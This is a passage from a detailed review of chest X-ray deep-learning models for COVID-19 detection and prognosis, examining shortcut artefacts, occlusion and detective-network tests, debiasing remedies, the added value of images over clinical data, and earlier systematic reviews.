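The team also trained networks on COVID-19 images from some sources and tested them on COVID-19 images from others, using only the lungs. The F1-score averaged 0.74 and the AUC was 0.90. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned to recognise COVID-19 rather than the source. But the training and test data both included RSNA images without COVID-19, so recognising that collection would have helped in the test. The result shows that some of the accuracy carries over to COVID-19 images from new sources, but the AUC of 0.90 probably overstates how much.

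Segmentation programs can also fail to outline lungs with extensive disease, as Haynes and colleagues note. This matters especially for prognosis, because the patients most likely to die may lose part of the diseased area from their images. A model can also use the outline itself as a clue, since an outline with a large piece missing probably indicates a very sick lung.

Several prognosis models, including those of Kim and colleagues, Bae and colleagues, and the "handcrafted" model in the Italian study, received only the lung region of each X-ray, so their accuracy cannot come from corner markers. To measure how much the rest of the image contributes, researchers would need to train the same network design on both the full images and the lung-only versions, as Teixeira and colleagues did for detection. The Italian study cannot isolate this contribution because it varied the type of model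 along with the part of the image it received.

### Covering the lungs

The opposite test hides the lungs and measures how much accuracy remains. Maguolo and Nanni trained new networks on images with the centre blacked out, which showed how much information about the images' source the borders contained. Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs only in the test images, which shows whether an already trained model responds to the rest of the picture.

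Six detection models were trained on 184 COVID-19 images from the collection of Cohen and colleagues and 5,000 Stanford images without COVID-19. The split into training and test images followed a published one. The two groups differed in resolution as well as source. The Stanford images were at most 500 pixels wide or high, whereas the COVID-19 images ranged up to 3,500 pixels.

For the occlusion test, the researchers covered the lungs in each test image with a black box. Any black box removes information, so they made a second set of images with the box in a random place. They also tested the models on three external datasets, without boxes. DarkCovidNet and Deep-COVID are widely cited COVID-19 detection models.

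| Model and pretraining | AUC, internal | AUC, random box | AUC, lungs covered | AUC, external datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Deep-COVID, photographs | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.68 |
| DenseNet-121, photographs | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.57–0.72 |
| DenseNet-121, photographs and chest X-rays | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.67–0.76 |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays including COVID-19 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.77–0.83 |
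| Small network, no pretraining | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51–0.61 |

Deep-COVID still had an AUC of 0.91 when a box covered the lungs, which signs of pneumonia cannot explain. DarkCovidNet, which was perfect on internal images, did little better than guessing on all three external datasets. The two models pretrained on chest X-rays lost most of their accuracy when the box covered the lungs, and they had the best results on the two external datasets that came from hospitals.

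Haynes and colleagues conclude that pretraining on X-rays discourages shortcuts. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. One of the two models had low internal accuracy, so its accuracy could not fall much on external data. The other started from weights that an earlier team had trained on more than 3,000 private COVID-19 images. Haynes and colleagues also judged stability by how much a model's AUC varied between datasets, and by that measure a model that guessed at random on every dataset would count as perfectly stable. The external AUCs of 0.74 and above are better evidence for pretraining.

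Shamout and colleagues found that pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs barely improved their prognosis model, but they tested it on patients from the same hospital system as the training data, where a shortcut would still have worked. The comparison would need to be repeated at a hospital outside that system to show whether X-ray pretraining made the model less dependent on local features.

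Covering the lungs with a box gives clearer evidence when a model stays accurate than when its accuracy falls. If it stays accurate, it must be using something outside the box, though this could be a marker, the shoulders, the heart or the contrast near the edges. If its accuracy falls, it may have been using signs of pneumonia, but it may also have been using the X-ray machine's contrast and sharpness, which were visible in the large area the box covers.

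Covering the lungs in the X-ray would be a particularly useful test for prognosis models because it requires no retraining. If a model still predicted death with an AUC near 0.70, it would be using something other than lung damage. No COVID-19 prognosis team appears to have tried this. The closest example is from Pyrros and colleagues, who covered one small square at a time, but they were studying predictions of chronic illness and healthcare costs.

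### Comparing types of image

Researchers can also leave the images intact and group them by projection, machine or quality. As with hospitals, a pooled AUC well above the AUC within each group is a sign that the model uses differences between the groups.

The Italian prognosis study compared accuracy on AP and PA images. In *Deep learning of chest X-rays can predict mechanical ventilation outcome*, Gourdeau, Potvin and colleagues (2022) compared it by image quality. They studied 161 patients with COVID-19 who received mechanical ventilation at five hospitals in Quebec, of whom 53 died and 108 went home.

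The study population removes two clues that complicate other prognosis studies. Every patient went on a ventilator, so a breathing tube in the image could not show who had needed one. The X-rays were also taken at the bedside, normally in AP projection, so projection could hardly distinguish patients who died from those who survived.

The team had little data and kept the model small. They trained a DenseNet-121 network to recognise common findings in Stanford's X-rays, then used it unchanged to turn each COVID-19 image into 1,024 numbers. A selection procedure kept two of these numbers, and a simple classifier used them to predict death or recovery. The AUC was 0.88 in cross-validation but 0.70 on 184 test images taken before or at intubation, so the model had fitted its training patients too closely. A score based on age, sex and other known risk factors had an AUC of 0.66, and combining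 it with the image raised the AUC to 0.74.

A radiology resident graded the quality of every image from 0 to 7. The model's AUC was 0.776 for images graded 6 or 7 and 0.701 for the rest. Gourdeau and colleagues expected this difference because an overexposed image contains less information about the disease. The difference would also be expected if the model based its predictions on the lungs.

The overall AUC provides no evidence that the model gained from the broad difference in image quality between the two groups. If the model had treated poor quality as a sign that a patient would die, combining the groups should have made ranking easier. But the AUC for all the images (0.702) was no better than the AUC for the poorer ones.

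These results rest on very few deaths, since the test set contained only 39 images of patients who died, some perhaps of the same patient. If those images were spread evenly between the quality groups, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about ±0.19 for the difference of 0.08. The published intervals are much narrower, but the researchers acknowledge that they leave out the uncertainty from the composition of the test set. The paper's group sizes are also inconsistent, since 73 better images and 121 poorer ones add up to 194 rather than 184.

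Even a reliable difference could have several explanations. Gourdeau and colleagues note that image quality depends on the patient's build and position, the operator and the machine. The patients with poor images may simply have been harder to rank. The team did not report results for each hospital, although with so few deaths at five hospitals, they would have been very imprecise.

### Training a network to find an artefact

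The most direct way to look for a suspected artefact is to build a network that can recognise nothing else. Zhang and colleagues did this for contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 detection data. They call the networks "certified shortcut detectives" and prepare each one as follows:

1. Take 46,894 X-rays without abnormal findings from a Boston hospital, and divide them at random into two equal groups.
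2. Change the contrast, or the sharpness, of every image in one group.
3. Train a network to tell the groups apart. Neither group has any disease to detect, so the network has to learn the artificial change.
4. Run the network on COVID-19 data that should not contain the shortcut. To pass, it must fail to separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, which means an AUC near 0.5.
5. Add the artificial change to one of those two patient groups. To pass, the network must now separate them almost perfectly.

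For step 4, the team used the Henry Ford Health images from Michigan, in which both patient groups came from the same hospitals and months. Five network designs had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.49 for contrast and 0.49 to 0.56 for sharpness. In step 5, all five separated the groups perfectly.

The team then applied the certified detectives to other detection datasets, including a later version of COVIDx with nearly 30,000 training images. The table shows how well the DenseNet detectives separated patients with COVID-19 from those without:

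| Dataset | AUC, sharpness detective | AUC, contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region, Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, several institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In COVIDx, a network that had never learned to recognise COVID-19 could identify many of the cases from sharpness or contrast alone. The researchers report no such shortcuts in the other three datasets, which medical professionals had curated. Some values differ slightly from 0.50, but the DenseNet sharpness detective had also scored 0.56 on the Michigan images, so the certification allowed deviations of this size.

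A detective model can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a particular model uses it. So Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary detection models on COVIDx and on the Michigan data. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. The Michigan model scored 0.78 on its own and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. COVIDx has many other defects, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop, but they are such useful clues that the model very probably used them.

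The contrast-based classifier also separated real X-rays from computer-generated ones almost perfectly. Adding generated images of patients who died to enlarge a small prognosis dataset could therefore introduce a new shortcut.

Each detective detects only the artefact it was trained on, so a dataset that passes may still contain others. In prognosis, a positive result would also be harder to interpret. Teixeira and colleagues note that portable machines produce images of different quality, and hospitals use them for patients who cannot move. If contrast predicted death, the reason might be the hospital, or that weaker patients had portable X-rays. Running the detectives separately on each hospital's patients would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues have published their trained networks, so a prognosis team could do this without building its own.

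### What prognosis researchers tested

The main COVID-19 prognosis studies leave large gaps:

| Test | Use in prognosis studies |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Wu and colleagues; *Deep learning approach for early prediction of COVID-19 mortality using chest X-ray*; maps built into the model of Shamout and colleagues |
| Lungs only | Kim and colleagues; Bae and colleagues; one model of Soda and colleagues |
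| One network design, with and without the background | No clear comparison; Wu and colleagues masked images in training but not in testing |
| Lungs covered in testing | None found |
| Results by type of image | Soda and colleagues (projection); Gourdeau and colleagues (quality) |
| Network trained to find an artefact or name the hospital | None found |

The tests that would best distinguish between the competing explanations are missing. A prognosis network may rely on the image contrast produced by a particular X-ray machine, as detection networks did, but this is inferred from the detection results. The inference is weaker where patients who died and patients who survived were X-rayed on the same machines.

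### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that networks can still easily identify the source of an X-ray. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to classify PA images by source, using the same four public collections as Dack and Dai, and it reached an F1-score of 0.993. They left printed text in the images, so the network may have relied on that text alone, but Dack and Dai had obtained almost the same score after removing most of the text. Neither study concerns COVID-19 outcomes, but both are relevant because researchers still use these collections to pretrain and test new models.

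A model may be able to learn an image's source without using it to predict disease. Pedersen and colleagues looked inside MedCLIP for signs that it uses the source. They attached 17 small classifiers, called linear probes, to successive layers of its image network and trained each probe to predict a disease. They measured confidence at each layer as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5.

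The idea came from experiments with artificial shortcuts. Noise spread across an image affected confidence in early layers, while a small coloured square affected it in later ones. For collapsed lungs, MedCLIP's confidence rose in the late layers, which could mean the model used chest drains, but signs of the disease could also emerge in those layers. The AUC was 0.84 for images with drains and 0.81 for those without. This gap is much smaller than that of an older network, for which the team cites AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77.

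The evidence on scanners is inconclusive. In the Spanish data, confidence in predictions of collapsed lungs rose early, which would fit a difference in image noise between machines. However, only four of the positive test images came from one of the two manufacturers, whose images also had an "R" on them. For enlarged hearts, which were much more common, the curves for the two manufacturers were similar. Probes trained to identify the machine would have tested more directly whether MedCLIP's layers contain that information.

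### Remedies

Removing printed text is the simplest remedy. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) present AutoQC in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. This free software corrects rotation, crops borders, standardises brightness and replaces text with plausible background. It also flags doubtful images for a person to check. The team developed and tested it with X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries.

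AutoQC removed all the text from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had no text to remove. It left some or all of the text in fewer than 3%. It wrongly painted over part of the lungs in about 0.5%, usually because of jewellery or metal on clothing. It also reduced the differences in brightness patterns between manufacturers. Its quality check caught only 34% of poor images, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels.

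Selby and colleagues measured the benefit of cleaning images with AutoQC on networks that identify the projection, not on detection or prognosis. A network trained on the original images became less accurate when the text was removed, so it had relied partly on the text. Networks trained on cleaned images did well whether or not text was present, so they could recognise the projection from the rest of the image. Cleaning a prognosis dataset with AutoQC would therefore not hide whether a patient had an AP X-ray.

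The team also found the projection (AP or PA) in the file header they checked for only 56.5% of images. Researchers who want to compare prognosis results between AP and PA images may have to label many of them themselves.

Randomly altering training images does little to hide which collection they came from. When Dack and Dai applied 13 kinds of change to brightness and texture, a network's F1-score for identifying the collection fell only from 0.993 to 0.983. It fell to 0.960 when they also blended pairs of images.

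Debiasing methods act on the network's internal features instead. *AI-Assisted Diagnosis for COVID-19 CXR Screening* (Barbano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2024) used one to detect COVID-19 in 1,601 X-rays from four Italian hospitals. The share of images showing COVID-19 ranged from 34% to 100% across the hospitals. By the paper's published counts, a rule based only on the hospital would correctly classify 71% of the images, compared with 57% for labelling every image COVID-19.

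Their method, FairKL, compares images with the same diagnosis. It measures how far apart their internal features are when the images come from the same hospital, and how far apart when they come from different ones. Training then reduces

total loss = diagnosis loss + λ × D(same hospital, different hospitals)

The term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of distances have the same distribution, and λ controls how much weight D gets. If the method works perfectly, the network places two COVID-19 images from different hospitals no farther apart, on average, than two from the same hospital.

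Average balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80, with gains of one to three points at every hospital. Barbano and colleagues give no margins of error for this improvement. All four hospitals were also in the training data, so the test does not show whether the method helps at a new one. At one hospital every patient had COVID-19, so a model that recognised the hospital could be right every time there. Without that hospital, the average rises from 0.75 to 0.77.

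Trivedi and colleagues used adversarial training to keep a detection network from encoding the source of its images. This had a larger measured effect on new data, raising AUC by 0.13, but they started from COVIDx, which left much more room for improvement than a typical prognosis dataset.

In prognosis, this remedy could also remove useful information. Where severe outcomes are more common at some hospitals than at others, as in the Italian study, signs of severe pneumonia help to identify the hospital, so a network trained not to encode the hospital may learn to ignore them. FairKL partly avoids this by comparing only patients with the same label. But "severe" can mean non-invasive ventilation at one hospital and death at another, so lung damage may still differ between patients with the same label.

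## What the image adds to clinical data, and whether any model was fit for use

A prognosis model that uses no shortcuts may still not be useful. By the time a COVID-19 patient has had a chest X-ray, the hospital usually knows the patient's age, blood oxygen and blood test results. If these predict the outcome as well as the image does, a doctor may learn nothing new even from a network that measures the lungs correctly. Testing whether the image improves predictions made from clinical data also helps to show what the network has learned, because an estimate of age from the bones adds nothing to a model that already includes age.

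### How much improvement to expect

Suppose an image model has an AUC of 0.75 and a clinical model has an AUC of 0.80. If the image only repeats information from the clinical data, a model that uses both will stay at 0.80. At the other extreme, the two scores may be unrelated among patients with the same outcome. If they also follow bell curves of equal spread,

combined AUC = Φ(√(a² + b²))

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x, and a and b are the values for which Φ(a) = 0.75 and Φ(b) = 0.80. The result is 0.86.

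Combining X-rays with clinical data tends to improve predictions, but by less than it would if the two models' scores were unrelated. In Madrid, the X-ray model of Wu and colleagues scored 0.81 and their records model 0.82. The combined model reached 0.85, compared with about 0.90 if the scores had been unrelated.

A small gain from adding the X-ray can mean that the network estimated the patient's age or that it measured the pneumonia correctly. Pneumonia that clouds the lungs also lowers blood oxygen, so an accurate measure of the pneumonia partly repeats the oxygen reading. A large gain shows that the image contained something the clinical data lacked, which might be lung damage, an illness missing from the records or a hospital's marker. The gain also depends on the clinical model, and will look larger if that model leaves out blood oxygen.

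### Ventilation and death depend on different things

O'Shea, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Intubation and mortality prediction in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, studied 801 patients admitted to a Boston hospital system in March and April 2020. An existing neural network scored each admission X-ray for the extent and density of lung opacity. The team then combined that score with 18 other variables, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and blood oxygen, in a statistical model. The fitting method, LASSO, shrinks the weight of any variable that adds little to the others, often to zero.

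The model predicted intubation or death within 7 days (243 patients) with an AUC of 0.82 in cross-validation. For death within 14 days (65 patients), the AUC was also 0.82. The main text gives no AUC for the X-ray score alone or the clinical data alone, but the published weights show how much each variable contributed. Converted to odds, they are:

| A rise of one standard deviation in | Odds of intubation or death within 7 days | Odds of death within 14 days |
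|---|---|---|
| X-ray score | × 1.54 | × 1.06 |
| Age | × 1.00 | × 1.79 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase | × 1.86 | × 1.00 |
| C-reactive protein | × 1.49 | × 1.00 |
| Blood oxygen | × 0.83 | × 0.97 |
| Kidney function | × 0.90 | × 0.67 |

The X-ray score clearly helped to predict the 7-day outcome, which consisted mostly of intubations. The model also had the patient's age but gave it no weight, so the score cannot have helped merely as a substitute for age. Age and kidney function contributed most to predicting death within 14 days, and the X-ray score added little. That may be partly because only 65 patients died, and LASSO shrinks weights more when there are few events.

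Age may have dropped out of the 7-day model because older patients are more likely to die but may be less likely to be offered intubation. Of the 36 patients who died within a week, 25 had never been intubated.

The 7-day result may be partly based on outcomes that had already happened. About 65 patients had a breathing tube on their first available X-ray. O'Shea and colleagues excluded those images but kept the patients in their totals, apparently estimating their missing scores from other data. Up to a quarter of the 243 patients with the outcome may therefore have had it before the team's data were collected.

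X-rays from 315 of the patients had also been used to develop the scoring network. When these patients were excluded, the LASSO model's AUC for death fell from 0.82 to 0.77, but that of another type of model stayed at 0.83.

*Early Prediction of COVID-19 Ventilation Requirement and Mortality* (Aljouie, Almazroa and colleagues, 2021), a study from Riyadh, found a similar difference between predicting ventilation and predicting death. Radiologists graded 12 zones of each patient's lungs from 0 to 2, and conventional classifiers used those grades, so no neural network processed the images.

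The X-ray grades alone predicted ventilation, with or without a breathing tube, with an AUC of 0.85. Adding age, sex, blood counts and other illnesses raised it to 0.87. A list of the patient's other illnesses predicted death with an AUC of 0.80, better than the X-ray grades did. Combining all the data raised this to 0.83.

The team excluded patients with orders limiting resuscitation from the ventilation analysis, so such orders cannot explain why lung damage predicted ventilation so well. But the clinical data did not include blood oxygen or breathing rate, which doctors use to decide on ventilation. The X-ray grades may have served as a proxy for these measurements.

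Both studies suggest that an X-ray can add information about who will need breathing support by showing lung damage. They give much less reason to expect it to improve predictions of death. O'Shea and colleagues also cite a British study of more than 1,000 patients in which X-ray findings had no meaningful association with death or discharge within 30 days.

### Repeated X-rays of ventilated patients

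A single X-ray cannot show whether the lungs are getting better or worse. Duanmu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning of longitudinal chest X-ray and clinical variables*, followed 186 COVID-19 patients on ventilators at a New York hospital, 76 of whom died. They trained networks on X-rays, clinical data or both, collected on different days after ventilation began. The table shows the networks' cross-validated AUCs for predicting death.

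| Days of data | X-rays | Clinical data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Day 5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Days 1–3 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Days 3–5 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Days 1–5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

As in the Quebec study, every patient had a breathing tube, so a model could not use the tube's presence to predict the outcome. Using more days of data improved all three kinds of model, and the combined model always scored highest. With five days of data, adding the X-rays raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.87, but this gain was not statistically significant.

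The clinical model was also a weak baseline, at least on day 1. The median age was 67 among patients who died and 56 among survivors. If ages in each group were roughly normally distributed, the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.76 for age alone. The day-1 clinical network used dozens of variables but scored only 0.69, probably because it was trained on too few patients to make good use of them. X-rays might have added less to a simpler clinical model.

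The same networks predicted how long a patient would stay on the ventilator. With five days of data, their average error was 3.1 days using X-rays, 2.9 using clinical data and 2.6 using both. Such predictions might help a hospital plan its intensive care beds, but they come too late for triage in the emergency department. Duanmu and colleagues left out patients with less than five days of data, a group that would include those who died or recovered quickest.

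### Choosing which networks to combine

The strongest evidence that images add to clinical data comes from further work on the six-hospital Italian data, where clinical data alone had slightly outperformed images alone. In *Multi-objective optimization determines when, which and how to fuse deep networks*, Guarrasi and Soda argue that the best image network and the best clinical network may not make the best pair, since both may fail on the same patients.

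They trained a range of standard image networks and four networks for clinical data, then compared the possible combinations. Each combination got one score for accuracy and another for diversity, which is high when its members make different mistakes. The search chose the combination with the smallest value of

(1 − accuracy)² + (1 − diversity)²

For example, a combination with an accuracy of 0.78 and a diversity of 0.40 scores 0.05 + 0.36 = 0.41, while one with an accuracy of 0.76 and a diversity of 0.60 scores 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22. The search selects the second because its score is lower, even though it is less accurate.

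The search selected three image networks and one clinical network, which the two researchers then trained together. They tested the combined model in cross-validation, on each of the six hospitals after leaving that hospital out of training, and on 283 patients from two new hospitals. The table shows accuracy in separating mild from severe cases.

| Model | Cross-validation | Hospital left out | Two new hospitals |
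|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical network | 74.9% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| Best single image network | 74.6% | 71.7% | 73.4% |
| Three image networks | 76.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| Three image networks and clinical network | 79.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |

Adding the images to the clinical network raised accuracy by four to six percentage points in all three tests. At the two new hospitals, this meant correct predictions for about 17 more of the 283 patients. A marker or machine found only at the original hospitals is very unlikely to have produced this gain.

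The comparison favours the images somewhat, because it uses three image networks but only one clinical network. Combining networks often helps even when they all use the same data, as the third row shows. In the original study of these patients, a conventional classifier also did slightly better with the clinical data in cross-validation, at 75.7%. "Severe" mostly meant that a patient had received breathing support or intensive care, so the result fits the finding from Boston and Riyadh that lung damage helps to predict treatment.

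In Guarrasi and Soda's model, the final layer gave the clinical network more weight than any of the three image networks. Guarrasi and Soda report that the image networks together received 59% of the weight, and conclude that images were the more important kind of data, but equal weights for all four networks would have given images 75%. The images included everything in a rectangle around the lungs, so the gain could come from heart size or posture as well as from pneumonia.

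### What the 2020 review rejected

In the best-known assessment of whether these models were ready for hospitals, Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models they reviewed was. However, their review provides less evidence about networks that predict outcomes from X-rays than people often assume.

The search found 2,212 papers, or 2,150 without duplicates. The reviewers kept 415 after reading titles and abstracts, and 319 after reading the full texts. They then rejected any paper that did not describe its methods well enough for others to repeat the work, which left 61. Of the 215 deep-learning papers rejected at this stage, 61% did not properly explain how the researchers chose the final model, and 58% did not explain how they prepared the images.

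Two reviewers then rated each remaining paper's risk of bias in four areas: the choice of patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Counting the published ratings separately for the two tasks shows a clear difference:

| | Detection only (43 papers) | Prognosis (18 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of bias in the choice of patients | 37 | 8 |
| Low risk of bias in the analysis | 4 | 6 |
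| High risk of bias in at least one area | 40 | 14 |
| Some external validation | 5 | 8 |

Two of the 18 prognosis papers also covered detection. One of the five external validations in the detection papers used a test collection that contained the training data, so it was not really external.

The prognosis papers had fewer of the faults that made detection models look almost perfect, such as comparing adult patients with children. Their weaknesses were more often in the analysis, where eight had a high risk of bias. The reviewers attribute most high-risk ratings for analysis to small numbers of COVID-19 patients, reliance on a single held-out test set and incomplete measures of performance. They counted only seven prognosis models that combined images with clinical data, so most of the papers could not show whether the image added anything.

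Three of the four prognosis papers in the review that used X-rays described networks that graded the severity of lung disease. The fourth predicted critical illness from hand-designed image measures and clinical data. Shamout and colleagues in New York trained a deep network on patients' outcomes, but none of these four papers did. The review's conclusion therefore does not cover that kind of model, which later became common. Its warnings still apply, including the warning that an algorithm may associate severe disease with the AP view rather than with anything in the lungs.

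### Why AUCs from 0.68 to 0.98 are not a typical accuracy

A later review, *Prognosis of COVID-19 using Artificial Intelligence* (Motamedian, Mohaghegh and colleagues, 2024), covered more outcome models. It searched for papers up to March 2023 and included 36 that predicted severity, ventilation, intensive care or death from X-rays or CT scans. The AUCs for ventilation or intensive care ranged from 0.68 to 0.98.

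The middle of this range, about 0.83, is not a reliable estimate of a typical model's AUC, because a range depends only on the two most extreme studies, and small studies produce extreme results by chance. For example, if every model had a true AUC of 0.77 and every test set contained 20 patients with the outcome and 80 without, about 95% of the measured AUCs would lie between 0.64 and 0.90.

The top of this range, an AUC of 0.981 for ventilation, comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for the Early Prediction of Ventilator Support* (2022), whose model did not process any X-rays. It used the Riyadh data, including the radiologists' grades, blood counts and lists of illnesses. Motamedian and colleagues had planned to exclude results that combined images with clinical and laboratory data, so by their own rule they should have excluded this figure.

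There is also reason to doubt the figure itself. Few of the Riyadh patients died or needed ventilation, so Aljouie and colleagues balanced the groups with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial patients by combining data from real ones. For example, it might combine two patients who died at 70 and 80 into an artificial patient who died at 75. This is legitimate in training data, and they used it only there. If artificial patients were also in the test data, the model would be tested on close copies of patients it had learned from.

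The later study does not report keeping its synthetic patients out of the test data. For predicting death, the AUC of a simple decision tree rose from 0.57 on the original data to 0.78 after the synthetic patients were added. A leak into the test data would produce such a jump.

The lowest and highest accuracies in the ventilation group, 52% and 97%, also come from the same Riyadh patients. The 52% is for sorting patients into three groups (no ventilation, ventilation without a tube, and ventilation with one) using only the radiologists' grades, where guessing would give 33%. The 97% is for sorting them into two groups using all the data. Since the patients and X-rays were the same, the gap reflects differences in the task, the inputs and the way of testing.

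Motamedian and colleagues also pooled the results, which gave a more plausible AUC of 0.77 for ventilation and 0.76 for death. Each estimate comes from only four studies, some of which contributed more than one model. The pooled AUC for grading severity was 0.95. Severity is easier to predict because the correct grade often comes from the same image, whereas ventilation or death happens later and depends on many other factors.

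Motamedian and colleagues rated 27 of the 36 studies as having a low risk of bias, which looks far better than the ratings from 2020. Much of the difference comes from how the reviews summarized risk. Roberts and colleagues counted the papers with a high risk in any one area, whereas Motamedian and colleagues rated a study low-risk overall if at least three of four areas were low-risk. Ten studies with a high risk in one area were therefore still rated low-risk overall. Both reviews included a CT model by Lassau and colleagues. The earlier review, which used the preprint, rated it high-risk for patient selection and outcome, while the later one rated it low-risk overall.

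Despite the favourable ratings it gives, the 2024 review does not recommend any model for daily practice, on the grounds that the studies lack independent external validation. That is too sweeping, because the 36 studies include one of the Pennsylvania model, which Jiao and colleagues tested in Rhode Island. But few of the models had passed such a test, and passing it would not have been enough to show that a model was fit for use.

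### From accuracy to use

Roberts and colleagues found that most papers reported sensitivity and specificity without stating the threshold used. They advise researchers to fix the threshold on the development data before testing, and note that the American regulator would reject an application that left this out.

They also recommend decision curve analysis, which measures whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than harm. It starts from the number of false alarms that doctors would accept in order to find one more patient who will die. If they would accept four,

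net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms / 4) / number of patients

In the earlier example of 200 patients, the model flagged 30 who died and 40 who survived, so its net benefit is (30 − 40/4) / 200 = 0.10. Suppose this model used only clinical data, and adding the X-ray changed the counts to 32 and 38. The net benefit would rise to (32 − 38/4) / 200 = 0.1125. This is equivalent to finding 12 or 13 more of the patients who will die per 1,000 admitted, with no extra false alarms. A full analysis repeats the calculation for other exchange rates, because doctors who are short of beds will accept fewer false alarms.

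Even this calculation assumes that doctors act on the alarms and that acting helps. Roberts and colleagues expect the most meaningful evaluation to come from prospective studies, which test a model on new patients as they arrive. The live test in New York did not affect care, and the one in Rhode Island included too few COVID-19 patients to test prognosis. Both tests showed that hospitals could run such models during a pandemic, but they did not measure whether the models improved patients' outcomes. To measure that, a trial would have to give the predictions to some doctors and not others, then compare their patients' outcomes.
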